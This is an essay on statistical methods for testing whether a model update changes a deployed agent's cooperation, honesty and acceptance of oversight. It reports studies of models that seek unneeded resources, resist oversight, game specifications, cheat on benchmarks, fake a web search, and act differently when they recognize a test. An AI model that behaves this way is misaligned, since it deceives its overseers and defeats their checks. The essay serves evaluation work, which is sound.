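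A random sample of logs would be mostly routine orders. If one case in fifty involves a real conflict of interest, 500 random cases will contain about ten. The tester should therefore first sort the cases by type (requests for scarce stock, requests for advance payment, complaints and late deliveries) and draw enough from each. To calculate an overall rate, the tester then has to weight each type by how often it occurs in the agent's work.

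The log holds only one choice by the old version for each case, and that choice may have been an unlikely one. Running both versions several times on every case and comparing how often they make each choice is better. This requires access to the old model, so an operator that has received a retirement notice should collect the old model's extra answers before the shutdown date, even if it hasn't chosen a replacement.

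Testers can also use replays to build matched pairs. They take a real request, change the sender and run both versions. Both keep the small, untidy details that invented tasks usually lack, such as a half-finished thread about a different order.

### When the recorded replies no longer fit

Replay works well for testing a single decision but not a whole conversation, because the logged replies were written to the old version. Suppose a supplier asked for payment in advance, the old version asked for shipping documents, and the supplier sent them. The new version asks for a 5% discount instead, but in the next logged message the supplier still says that the documents are attached. If the replay continues, the new version may refuse the payment because the supplier appears to be ignoring its request. The test would record the refusal as a loss of trust, although the mismatched log caused it.

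Small differences add up quickly. If the new version's message is close enough to the old one's with probability $q$ at each turn, the log still fits after $n$ turns with probability

$$q^n$$

With $q = 0.9$, that is 35% after ten turns. Even with $q = 0.95$ it is only 60%.

Discarding the conversations that diverge makes the comparison even less reliable, because it keeps only those in which the two versions acted alike. The comparison would then show little change, however much the new version's behavior had changed in the discarded conversations.

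Some divergence is easy to repair. If the new version looks up a different file from the old one, the tester can supply it from a copy of the company's database as it stood that day. But the log doesn't contain a person's reply to a message that the old version never sent. There are two ways to handle this, and each has a drawback.

One is to score only the next decision. The tester gives the new version the real history, records its choice and stops there. Every message it reads is genuine, and thousands of cases cost little. But the old version helped to create all these situations, and the new one might create different ones. Suppose that both versions give in to 10% of calm suppliers and to 50% of angry ones. The old version's messages anger 10% of suppliers, while the new version is blunter and angers 40%. On the recorded cases, both versions give in at the same rate:

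$$0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 14\%$$

At work, the new version would give in much more often:

$$0.6 \times 10\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 26\%$$

Scoring one decision at a time would miss the change completely, because the new version differs in how it treats suppliers beforehand.

The recorded history can also hide a change because it contains the old version's messages, and a language model may imitate the style of the text before it. A new version that would normally be curt might stay polite after five polite messages that appear to be its own. Testers can roughly estimate the strength of this effect by checking how much the difference between the two versions shrinks after the first decision in each conversation. If the versions differ a lot at the first message and hardly at all by the sixth, the history is probably making the new one act like the old one.

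The other remedy is to continue the conversation with a simulated counterpart. When the new version departs from the log, a language model takes over as the supplier, replying on the basis of the conversation so far and whatever else the company knows about the supplier. The tester can then see whether the new version keeps a promise or forgives a late delivery. However, the rest of the conversation is made up, and the simulated supplier may be more patient than the real one or accept explanations that the real one would have rejected.

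The operator can check for this by having the old version finish some recorded conversations from the halfway point with the simulated suppliers, then comparing the endings with the real ones. If real suppliers accepted a late payment in 40% of cases and the simulated ones accept it in 85%, the simulated suppliers are too lenient to use for credit decisions. The operator should compare the new version's simulated endings with the old version's simulated endings, never with the real ones. Otherwise any bias in the simulated suppliers will look like an effect of the update.

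For most operators, I would score single decisions on many cases and continue only a few dozen conversations. I would choose those conversations from the types where the versions already differ or where the outcome depends on several exchanges.

### Privacy limits on using logs

Logs of an agent's work contain other people's information. The procurement agent's logs include suppliers' bids, the names and phone numbers of their staff, and perhaps a message explaining that a delivery is late because the driver is ill. The suppliers wrote to the company to do business, and most would not expect their emails to be used in tests.

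In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect personal data for stated purposes and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. Whether testing a new model is compatible depends on factors such as how close it is to the original purpose, how sensitive the data is and what safeguards the company has. The company must also use no more data than it needs, so 500 well-chosen cases are easier to justify than a full year of email. Confidentiality clauses in supplier contracts may set further limits. These concerns are greater when the new model comes from a different provider, because the replay then sends the logs to a company that had no part in the original exchange.

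Removing names helps, but people and companies may still be identifiable from the records. If the company replaces each name with a code and keeps the key, it still holds personal data. A supplier may also be easy to recognize from what it sells.

Redaction can change the agent's behavior too. If a supplier is "Company A" in one email and "Company F" in the next, the agent can't see that it has dealt with this supplier for years, so each real name needs one invented name throughout the case. Rounding amounts is also risky, because a \$9,800 payment might need no approval under a \$10,000 limit but would reach that limit if rounded up. The operator can measure the effect of redaction by giving the old version both the original and the redacted copies of some cases. The old version already processed the originals in its normal work, so this doesn't expose the data to a new provider. If its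 choices differ between the copies, the redaction has removed information that mattered to its decisions.

Where the law or a contract rules out replay, the operator can still count how often each kind of situation arises in its logs and write new cases in the same proportions. These cases lose some of the detail of real work, but they are safe to send to any provider. The tester can also keep them for years, while real messages may have to be deleted on a schedule.

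## Telling a change from noise

Two versions of an agent will almost never score the same on a test, even if they behave alike, because chance affects every run. Suppose both versions of the procurement agent go through 400 test episodes. Each episode is one complete situation in which another department proposes a swap of scarce parts and the agent either cooperates or refuses. The old version cooperates in 280 episodes (70%) and the new version in 260 (65%). The tester has to decide whether the new version really is less cooperative and, if so, whether the fall exceeds the 5 points the operator will accept.

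### Comparing the old version with itself

The tester starts with a null test, running the old version through all the episodes twice. The true difference between the two runs is zero, so any measured difference is noise. With a cooperation rate of 70%, two runs of 400 independent episodes each will differ by 5 percentage points or more about one time in eight. With 100 episodes each, this happens about 49% of the time, so a 5-point gap between the old and new versions does not prove that cooperation changed.

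A formula can predict this much, but a null test also reveals faults in the test itself, such as a harness that kept memory between runs or a price file that someone edited overnight. Kaplan found that the same unmodified model's scores could differ by up to about 3 points between server instances. The tester should therefore alternate between the old and new versions on the same days, so that such differences affect both equally.

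A single null test can't show how often the procedure raises false alarms. Kaplan ran every question twice on 40 model setups. On his questions about self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points, and the analysis wrongly flagged a change in 2 of the 40 setups, which matches the intended false alarm rate of 5%. If the old model is no longer available, the operator can still run null tests on the new one.

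### Comparing the versions on the same items

Both versions should face the same requests, with the same stock levels and the same wording. The tester can then compare them request by request:

| | New version cooperates | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version cooperates | 232 | 48 |
| Old version refuses | 28 | 92 |

The versions disagree on 76 of the 400 requests, or 19%. The fall of 5 points is what remains after the 28 changes in one direction cancel part of the 48 in the other. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

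$$\sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.19 - 0.05^2}{400}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

where $d$ is the share of requests on which the versions disagree, $\Delta$ the difference between their rates and $n$ the number of requests. If the tester ignored the pairing and compared only the two totals, the standard error would be 3.3 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a 2024 guide to the statistics of model tests, gives formulas for both cases.

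Some requests are easy for any version to grant and others are hard. Pairing removes that variation by comparing the versions on the same request. If the request made no difference to either version's choice, the two would disagree on about 44% of requests by chance, and pairing would not help.

Singh (2026, *Certifying Compressed Language Models*) collected 1,707 comparisons between models and compressed copies that cost less to run. Pairing, which compares the two models' answers to each test item, cut the number of items needed to about a quarter. A new version usually differs more from the old one than a compressed copy does, so pairing will probably save less when testing an update. But Taubenfeld and colleagues found that a model mostly repeats itself on the same scenario, which suggests that the savings could still be large for tests of social behavior.

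The table also shows changes that don't appear in the average. If the new version had switched to refusal on 40 requests and to cooperation on 40 others, both versions would cooperate 70% of the time, yet one request in five would get a different answer. This can happen in real updates. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave successive versions of two small models the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored only 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but it was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, with the losses concentrated in physics. For the procurement agent, the tester should check whether the 48 new refusals come mostly from one department.

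Single runs are a poor way to find out which items changed. When Cacioli compared one answer per question from each Llama version, the comparison missed 42% of the questions with a reliable change, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. A tester who wants to know how the agent treats a particular supplier therefore needs to run the same case several times. To estimate the overall rate, it is usually better to run more cases than to repeat the same ones.

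### From an interval to a verdict

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true difference. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, and intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of tests. For the 400 paired requests, the interval runs from −9.2 to −0.8 points. The whole interval is below zero, so the new version very probably cooperates less. The unpaired interval would run from −11.5 to +1.5 points, which includes zero, so the tester would have missed the change.

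The operator also wants to know whether the fall exceeds 5 points. For this, testers usually use a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% chance of error at each end, because each limit concerns only one end. The verdict depends on where the interval lies:

| 90% interval for the change | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above −5 points | −3.5 to +1.5 | Pass |
| Entirely below −5 points | −12.0 to −6.0 | Fail |
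| Includes −5 points | −8.6 to −1.4 | Inconclusive |

In the last row, the procurement agent has become less cooperative, but 400 requests aren't enough to tell whether the fall is larger than the operator accepts. The tester can run more episodes, preferably a number fixed before the first result came in. If the true fall is very close to 5 points, even thousands more may not settle it, and the people responsible for purchasing will have to decide without a clear answer.

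The same method works for behavior that should improve. The operator wants approvals of unsound credit to fall by at least 10 points, so the new version passes only if the whole interval lies below −10.

A real difference can also be small enough to ignore. *NOLLI*, a 2026 benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, tests whether each of 12 models performs equivalently in the two languages, within a margin of 10 points. Four models had a statistically significant gap, but none of these gaps was larger than 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed the test. With enough data, almost any difference becomes significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a 2026 study of what models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to detect effects far too small to matter. It therefore reports the tightest margin the data support. An operator could do the same and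 say, for example, that cooperation has fallen by no more than 3.5 points.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no change"

A test can find no significant difference because it ran too few episodes. If the true cooperation rate falls from 70% to 60% and the tester runs 50 independent episodes per version, the test will detect the fall only about 18% of the time. An operator who treated every nonsignificant result as a pass would approve the new version more than four times in five, and running fewer episodes would make approval even more likely.

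Two of Kaplan's results show how much the interval matters. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, Llama 3.1 8B declined unneeded resources 2.2 points less often than the original model. A Qwen model fine-tuned on mostly harmful advice and tested with its reasoning on declined them 2.3 points less often than one fine-tuned on correct advice. Neither difference was significant, but the 90% interval extended to a drop of 8.6 points for Llama and 4.3 for Qwen. With a margin of 5 points, the Qwen comparison would pass and the Llama comparison would be inconclusive.

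Companies and researchers often claim that two models are equivalent without this kind of evidence. Singh examined 16 published claims, in research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documents, that a compressed model was as good as the original. None of them stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. The claims may well be true, but readers cannot check them.

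### How many episodes a test needs

The number depends on what the operator wants to show. To detect a fall from an old rate $p_1$ to a new rate $p_2$, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent episodes. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. For a fall from 70% to 60%, the result is about 353 episodes per version. For a fall to 65%, it is about 1,370, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

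A non-inferiority test, which *Beyond Point Estimates* describes as a way to choose a cheaper or simpler model, has to show that the rate has not fallen by more than a margin $m$. If the old and new versions both have a true rate of $p$, each needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

episodes. For a rate of 70% and a margin of 5 points, that is about 1,040 per version, with a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power.

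| Goal | Episodes per version |
|---|---|
| Detect a fall from 70% to 60% | 353 |
| The same, if related items triple the variance | 1,060 |
| Detect a fall from 70% to 65% | 1,370 |
| Show that 70% has not fallen by more than 5 points | 1,040 |
| The same, with paired items and 20% disagreement | 495 |

The figure of 1,040 assumes that nothing has changed. If the new version cooperates 2 points less, it is still within the margin, but proving this takes about 2,940 episodes per version. The test also needs more episodes when the rate must stay within 5 points in both directions. Singh uses the same basic formula for two-sided limits, but with the resulting sample size, an unchanged model has only a 60% chance of passing because it must clear both limits. An 80% chance requires about 1,440 independent episodes per version.

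All these calculations depend on the episodes being independent. Ten rounds of one prisoner's dilemma aren't ten independent episodes, because an early defection affects the rest of the game. Paraphrases of one request are also related. If each request has $k$ versions, and the results within a group have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (k - 1)\rho$$

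With six paraphrases and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 3. Detecting the fall from 70% to 60% would then take about 1,060 episodes per version, or 177 requests with six paraphrases each. Treating the paraphrases as independent would make the interval much too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, avoids this by calculating intervals from repeated random draws of whole groups rather than individual items.

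At 15 cents a game, 1,040 games with each of two versions would cost about \$310, which is affordable. An operator can afford only a few long simulations, which might reveal a dramatic change but not a fall of 5 points. It makes sense to use games and single replayed decisions to test narrow margins, and long simulations to look for new kinds of misconduct.

### How precisely Kaplan could measure a disposition

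Kaplan's October 2026 experiment illustrates the whole procedure. He tested for self-interest, using the questions about unneeded resources and powers, and for acceptance of oversight, meaning whether a model would let its operator stop or modify it. Both tests used chat questions, not economic games, so his figures show what such a test can achieve but not how precisely an operator can measure cooperation.

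For each disposition, Kaplan wrote 30 basic questions, called stems, and another model wrote six paraphrases of each. Every model setup answered all 180 questions twice. A judge model then sorted the answers into categories, such as taking the resource, declining it or hedging. To compare two models, Kaplan paired their answers to each question. To calculate the confidence intervals, he drew 30 stems at random, with repeats allowed, and did this 10,000 times, keeping the paraphrases of each stem together.

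The smallest shift Kaplan could detect with 80% power ranged from about 3 to 11 points. It was smallest when the model almost always gave the same kind of answer. For example, Qwen with reasoning on declined the extra resources about 95% of the time, and he could detect a shift of about 3 points. Llama declined them only about 63% of the time, so the limit was 8 to 11 points. Detecting a 5-point shift in the less predictable models would take 50 to 140 stems. Kaplan also tested 35 harmful requests without paraphrases, for which the limit was 11 to 23 points.

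If the old version already cooperates about 95% of the time, there is little room to measure an increase. An operator that cares about changes in both directions should choose situations in which the old version's cooperation rate is not close to 0% or 100%, though it will need to run more of them.

Most of the noise came from the tested models. The judge model accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time when Kaplan had it rescore 600 answers. A better judge would therefore have improved precision very little, while more questions would have helped a lot.

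The same judge must score both versions of the agent. Its biases largely cancel out when it scores both, but not if the provider updates it in between. *LLM Judges as Raters*, a 2026 study of models that grade essays, tested five changes of judge version, and each one altered how strictly the judge marked. The tester should keep every answer from the old version of the agent so that a new judge can rescore both sets if the original judge is retired.

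### Testing several measures at once

An operator that tests eight independent measures at the 5% level will often get a false alarm. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%$$

Measures taken from the same episodes are usually correlated, which tends to lower this figure, but it will still be well above 5%.

Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The tester calculates a p-value for each of the eight measures, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/8, or 0.00625, to count as significant. The next must be below 0.05/7, or about 0.0071, and so on until one fails. If the two smallest are 0.004 for stock sharing and 0.02 for sound credit, only the change in stock sharing is significant, because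 0.02 is above 0.0071.

The correction makes real changes harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% with 80% power at the strictest threshold would take about 575 independent episodes per version, up from 353. The operator can limit this increase by testing only the few measures that matter.

When the new version has to pass a non-inferiority test on every measure, no correction for multiple tests is needed to limit wrongful approval, because a version with an unacceptable fall on one measure still has at most a 5% chance of passing that measure's test. But if there are eight independent tests, each with 80% power, an unchanged version will pass all of them only 17% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about twice as many episodes for each measure, or about 2,130 per version in the earlier example. An operator who can't run that many should expect some inconclusive results, even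 for a good update.

Comparing several candidate models increases the number of tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 shared questions, which makes 15 pairs of models. It concludes that claims about which model ranks higher are reliable only if the analysis accounts for both the number of comparisons and the fact that the models answered the same questions.

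The tester may also want to look for changes that nobody thought to measure. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, a 2026 paper, describes a method for comparing two models. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference between the two models' answers. The method then tests each proposed difference on answers that were not used to propose it. It uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported (here to 5%). This procedure is less strict than Holm–Bonferroni and better suited to a search that produces many candidates for closer study.

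### Checking the results as they arrive

With an ordinary test, the tester has to wait for the planned number of episodes before judging the result. Checking at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant difference raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. But running 1,000 episodes is wasteful when the first 200 already show a drastic change.

Richter and colleagues avoid this problem with a sequential test, which lets the tester check after every batch. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring function gives each answer a behavior score between 0 and 1. In their main experiments, the score measured toxicity. For the procurement agent, it could be the share of the requested stock it hands over.

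The test then works like a series of bets that the two versions behave differently. The bettor starts with a wealth of $W_0 = 1$, and after each batch of $k$ prompts the test updates it:

$$S_t = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1 + \phi_{t-1}(b_i) - \phi_{t-1}(b'_i)}{e^{\varepsilon}}, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} \times S_t$$

Here $b_i$ and $b'_i$ are the old and new versions' scores on prompt $i$, and $S_t$ is the betting score for the batch. The function $\phi$ is a small neural network that learns to give higher values to scores typical of the old version than to scores typical of the new one. It learns only from earlier batches, so it can't fit chance patterns in the current batch. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ sets how large a shift the operator accepts.

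For example, suppose $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\phi$ gives the old version's score a value of 0.3 and the new version's 0.1. The wealth then grows by a factor of $1.2/e^{0.05}$, or about 1.14. If the two values are equal, it shrinks by about 5%. The wealth therefore keeps growing only if the network keeps finding a difference larger than the tolerance.

The test stops and reports a change when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a false alarm. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is 20, which would take 23 pairs in a row like the one above. The threshold works because the test measures the shift between the versions by the largest average value of $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ that any allowed network could achieve. If this shift is no larger than $\varepsilon$, each factor averages at most

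$$\frac{1 + \varepsilon}{e^{\varepsilon}} \le 1$$

so the bettor has no advantage. A bettor who starts with 1 and has no advantage can reach 20 with a probability of at most 5%, however long the betting goes on.

The tolerance is easy to interpret when the score is 1 for cooperation and 0 for refusal. The values of $\phi$ must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, so the measured shift can't exceed the difference between the two cooperation rates. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a change of 5 percentage points or less in the cooperation rate is always within the tolerance. The tolerance is much harder to set for scores with many possible values, because Richter and colleagues' estimates of the shift kept growing as they added data.

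To test the method, they removed the safety training of three models in steps, producing ten altered copies of each. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 copies closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. When they compared the original models with themselves, false alarms stayed below 5%. With a tolerance, one fine-tuned model produced 3 false alarms in 24 runs at two of the settings. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, 24 runs would produce three or more about 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a problem.

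These were small models from 2024, so the detection rates are weak evidence about current agents. The method doesn't depend on the model, since it needs only the answers and a score. But the test alone isn't enough to approve an update. If the budget runs out before the wealth reaches 20, the test has found no change, and the tester still needs an interval to show how large an undetected change could be.

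### What AgentAssay adds

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay, released in March 2026, gives one of three verdicts and includes several ways to reduce the cost of testing. Its rule for regressions differs from the interval rule above. It reports a failure if the observed fall is statistically significant and at least as large as the margin. It reports a pass if the fall is not significant and the test had enough power to detect a fall as large as the margin. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

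This pass does not rule out a fall larger than the margin. Suppose the margin is 10 points, each version runs 278 independent episodes (enough for 80% power), and cooperation falls from 70% to 64%. The fall narrowly misses significance, so AgentAssay would report a pass. But the 90% interval for the change runs from −12.5 to +0.5 points, which includes falls larger than the margin, so the verdict should be inconclusive.

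The rule for a failure also misses more real falls than Bhardwaj expects. If the true fall equals the margin, the observed fall will be smaller than the margin about half the time, so the rule can detect the true fall in only about half of tests, although Bhardwaj states that a large enough sample guarantees the chosen power. An operator can keep the three verdicts but base them on the interval.

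AgentAssay decides when to stop testing early with the sequential probability ratio test, a method from the 1940s. After each trial, it calculates how much better the results fit a reduced pass rate than the required one, and it stops once the evidence is strong enough either way. In Bhardwaj's experiments, it stopped after 22 trials, while a test with a fixed number of trials used 100.

Most operators can probably expect to save less when they test social behavior. The agents in these experiments passed every trial, which is the fastest way to reach a favorable verdict, but cooperation rates are rarely that extreme. To distinguish a rate of 70% from one of 60%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 90% power, the method needs about 92 trials on average if the rate is still 70% and about 105 if it has fallen to 60%. A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 190. These figures also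 assume that the old version's rate is known exactly, so the tester needs to measure it accurately first.

AgentAssay can compare how the agent works as well as whether it passes. It turns each trace, the record of the agent's steps in one run, into a fingerprint of 14 numbers. These describe things like which tools the agent called, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, how it recovered from errors and what the run cost. A statistical test then checks whether the average fingerprints of two sets of runs differ.

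Bhardwaj reports that tests based on fingerprints detected behavioral changes in 86% of cases (79% in other parts of the paper), while tests based on the pass rate detected none. The pass rate was 100% throughout, so those tests had no change to detect. More importantly, Bhardwaj had not yet run the experiments in which he deliberately makes an agent worse. Without known changes and a null test, we can't tell how many of the detections were real, so the 86% is weak evidence of how well fingerprints would reveal a regression.

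Fingerprints could still help detect some changes in social behavior. If an accounts agent stops looking up approvals before it pays, its tool calls will show it. But if the procurement agent reads the same files and then refuses a request that it used to grant, the fingerprint may barely change. A new model that writes shorter messages could also set off a false alarm. A difference in fingerprints is a good reason to read some of the traces, but it doesn't show that cooperation or trust has changed.

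The largest saving Bhardwaj reports is 100%, for a system that reaches its verdicts from stored traces without running the agent. This can't apply to a model update, because stored traces of the old model contain no decisions by the new one and so can't show whether it cooperates less. Under Bhardwaj's own theorem on stored traces, detecting a regression requires runs of the new version, and his table of test types lists this test as impossible offline.

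Stored traces can still reduce the amount of testing, by half according to Bhardwaj, because the tester doesn't have to run the old version again. A large archive can save a little more. With 2,000 stored episodes of the old version on the same test, detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take about 205 independent episodes of the new version, compared with 353 of each version without an archive. The harness and test items must be the same as when the old version ran. Even then, the server differences that Kaplan found could shift the comparison by up to 3 points. While the old model is still available, the tester can check for this by rerunning it on a small sample of the stored episodes.

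## Changes that a test can miss

A new version can pass a test with plenty of episodes and sound statistics and still treat people differently from the old version in real use. For example, OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its 2025 GPT-4o update. Running more episodes doesn't help when the test uses the wrong setting, hides the change in an average, or relies on a judge model that scores the new version's behavior incorrectly.

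### Reasoning settings

Operators often shorten a model's reasoning or switch it off to save time and money. In Kaplan's fine-tuning experiment, this setting determined whether a large change was visible. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often Qwen3.5-9B declined unneeded resources than a version trained only on correct medical advice.

| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
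|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

When three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model changed by 30.4 points with reasoning off but by only 1.2 points with it on, which is within the noise. A tester who left reasoning on would have missed the change. The model also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off and to 2% with it on.

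Very little reasoning hid most of the shift. In a separate run, Kaplan capped the number of reasoning tokens. The shift was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points with 256 tokens, which is a few sentences, even though the cap usually cut the model off before it had finished. Kaplan also checked whether the model was planning to take the resources and then giving an innocent answer, which happened in only 6 of 349 replies.

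Kaplan offers three explanations, and more than one may be right. One is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Another is that reasoning restores some of the effect of the model's original safety training. The third is a ceiling effect, in which reasoning moves every version's score toward the top of the scale and leaves less room for differences, though this can explain only a small part of a 30-point gap.

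To separate the other two, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of meaningless filler, such as repeated dots. The shift was 22.9 points with no reasoning, about 15 with filler, and 4.7 when the model wrote its own reasoning. If the filler did reduce the shift, part of the reduction comes from having any text before the answer, which fits the idea that training changed mostly direct answers. But the difference between filler and no reasoning was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons.

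The finding comes from a single small model, because the other model Kaplan tested, Llama 3.1 8B, has no reasoning phase. Kaplan also caused the change on purpose, by using training data that contained no reasoning. Providers usually train their models' reasoning too, so a commercial update might not hide a change in this way. Reasoning also doesn't always improve behavior. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models exploit loopholes in their tasks slightly more often at higher reasoning effort, though the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

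The operator should therefore test both versions at every reasoning setting the agent uses. If the procurement agent handles routine orders at low effort and disputes at high effort, testing both settings requires two sets of episodes and costs about twice as much. A test with reasoning off is also worth running as an early warning, where the provider allows it. The tester should also count replies that run out of tokens. In his main experiments, Kaplan discarded these replies and asked again, and he suspects that this hid part of the shift, because the longest deliberations seemed to show more of it.

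### Averages that hide a change

An overall score can barely change while one disposition changes a lot. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested Qwen on seven dispositions before and after training it entirely on harmful advice. The combined score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16. He then wrote new questions for these two dispositions and found a smaller shift of 12 points in self-interest and an uncertain one in oversight. Some shrinkage was likely because he had picked the two that moved most.

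Even when an operator scores sharing, credit and order division separately, as in the procurement example, a single measure can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose the old version grants 60% of requests from each of four departments, and the new version grants 70%, 66%, 60% and 44%. The average of the four rates is still 60%, but the fourth department's rate has fallen by 16 percentage points.

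A tester can check for this with one extra calculation. With 100 paired requests per department, and the versions disagreeing on about a fifth of them, each department's change has a standard error $s$ of about 4.5 points. The tester adds up how far each department's change $\Delta_i$ lies from the average change $\bar\Delta$:

$$Q = \sum_i \frac{(\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)^2}{s^2} = \frac{10^2 + 6^2 + 0^2 + 16^2}{4.5^2} \approx 19$$

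If the update had affected all four departments equally, $Q$ would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time, so a value of 19 is strong evidence that the effects differed. This single test avoids the false alarms that come from testing each department separately. However, it finds only differences between groups that the tester thought to label. If the new version favors people who write long messages, dividing the requests by department may not reveal this.

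### Ceilings

A measure close to 100% can also hide a difference between versions. Suppose the chance that an agent cooperates follows an S-shaped curve,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $x$ is the strength of its tendency to cooperate. If an update lowers $x$ by 0.5, an agent that used to cooperate 50% of the time drops to 38%. One that cooperated 98% of the time drops only to 96.7%. The underlying change is the same, but few tests could detect the second one.

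A finer scale doesn't solve this. Kaplan had a second judge rate the replies from 1 to 7, but with reasoning on, 97% of the replies from the version trained on correct advice already scored 7. Making cooperation harder does help. The tester could add requests for parts that production will probably need within days, until the old version grants about half of them. Those requests may be rare in real work, so a 12-point fall on them might make little difference to the other departments. The tester should report the hard requests separately and use only the ordinary ones to estimate the effect at work.

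Some behaviors should occur almost never or almost always. An agent should never pay an invoice it knows to be false, for example. Operators care about small changes in these rates, but detecting them takes a lot of data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misconduct rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Harder test cases, which provoke misconduct more often, would need fewer replies, but they can't show how often it will occur in ordinary work.

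### Recognizing a test

Models can often detect that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. For every kind of traditional test, the copy labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, but it labeled only 5.4% of real conversations that way. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

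It is less clear whether recognizing a test changes what a model does. Kaplan found no sign that it does across his 30 self-interest questions, where answers to the questions that looked most like tests shifted no more than answers to the others. When he put 100 examples of harmful advice in the prompt, the model mentioned being tested in response to 75% of the questions, yet its behavior didn't change. But nearly all his questions looked like tests, with an average rating of 6 out of 7, so he had few natural-looking ones to compare them with. He also didn't test a model that deliberately hides a change.

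Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) call the evidence mixed in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They cite one study in which awareness of being tested had little influence on open models, and others in which it made models refuse more harmful requests or take fewer covert actions. They also mention that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a leading model, which Kaplan identifies as Claude Opus 4.6, because the model so often said that it was being tested.

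Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, note that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it treats the request as having no real consequences. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes tests of Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell close to zero when the environment was more realistic and had fewer nudges to misbehave. I think it is safest to assume that recognizing a test changes how some models behave in some situations, and that an operator can't tell in advance whether its own agent is affected. Most of this evidence concerns harmful requests and sabotage, so it is only weak evidence about how agents share stock or give credit.

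If both versions recognize tests equally often and react in the same way, the comparison between them is still useful. The danger is that they differ. Suppose the old version shares stock 60% of the time whether or not it suspects a test. The new version shares 50% of the time at work and 65% when it recognizes a test, which it does in two thirds of the episodes. Its measured rate is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 65\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 50\% = 60\%$$

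so the test finds no change, although sharing at work has fallen by 10 points. Differences like this do occur. In peralice's quick test, a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark reduced cheating far more in Fable 5.2 than in Fable 5.1.

The tester can't rule this out by searching the agent's reasoning for remarks about tests. Heidari and colleagues studied six open models and found an internal signal in each that partly separated test prompts from real ones. The models showed signs of recognizing a test in at most 6.1% of their replies, and these replies were hardly more likely than others to have a strong internal signal. A new version that mentions tests less often may therefore recognize them just as well.

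The best way to keep a model from recognizing a test is to use real cases. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, signs of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in ordinary use, far closer than in traditional tests. Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools depend on files and records that change. For coding agents at OpenAI, a language model imitated the tools' replies. A second model could not tell the imitations from the real thing when the first could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only network services. Without these aids, the imitations fooled the second model only 11.6% of the time.

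A realistic replay can still mispredict how often a behavior occurs. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted from replays that this would happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay system and the real one. Realism also can't remove clues in the task itself. If a supplier offers the procurement agent a bribe, the agent may suspect a test however authentic the email looks.

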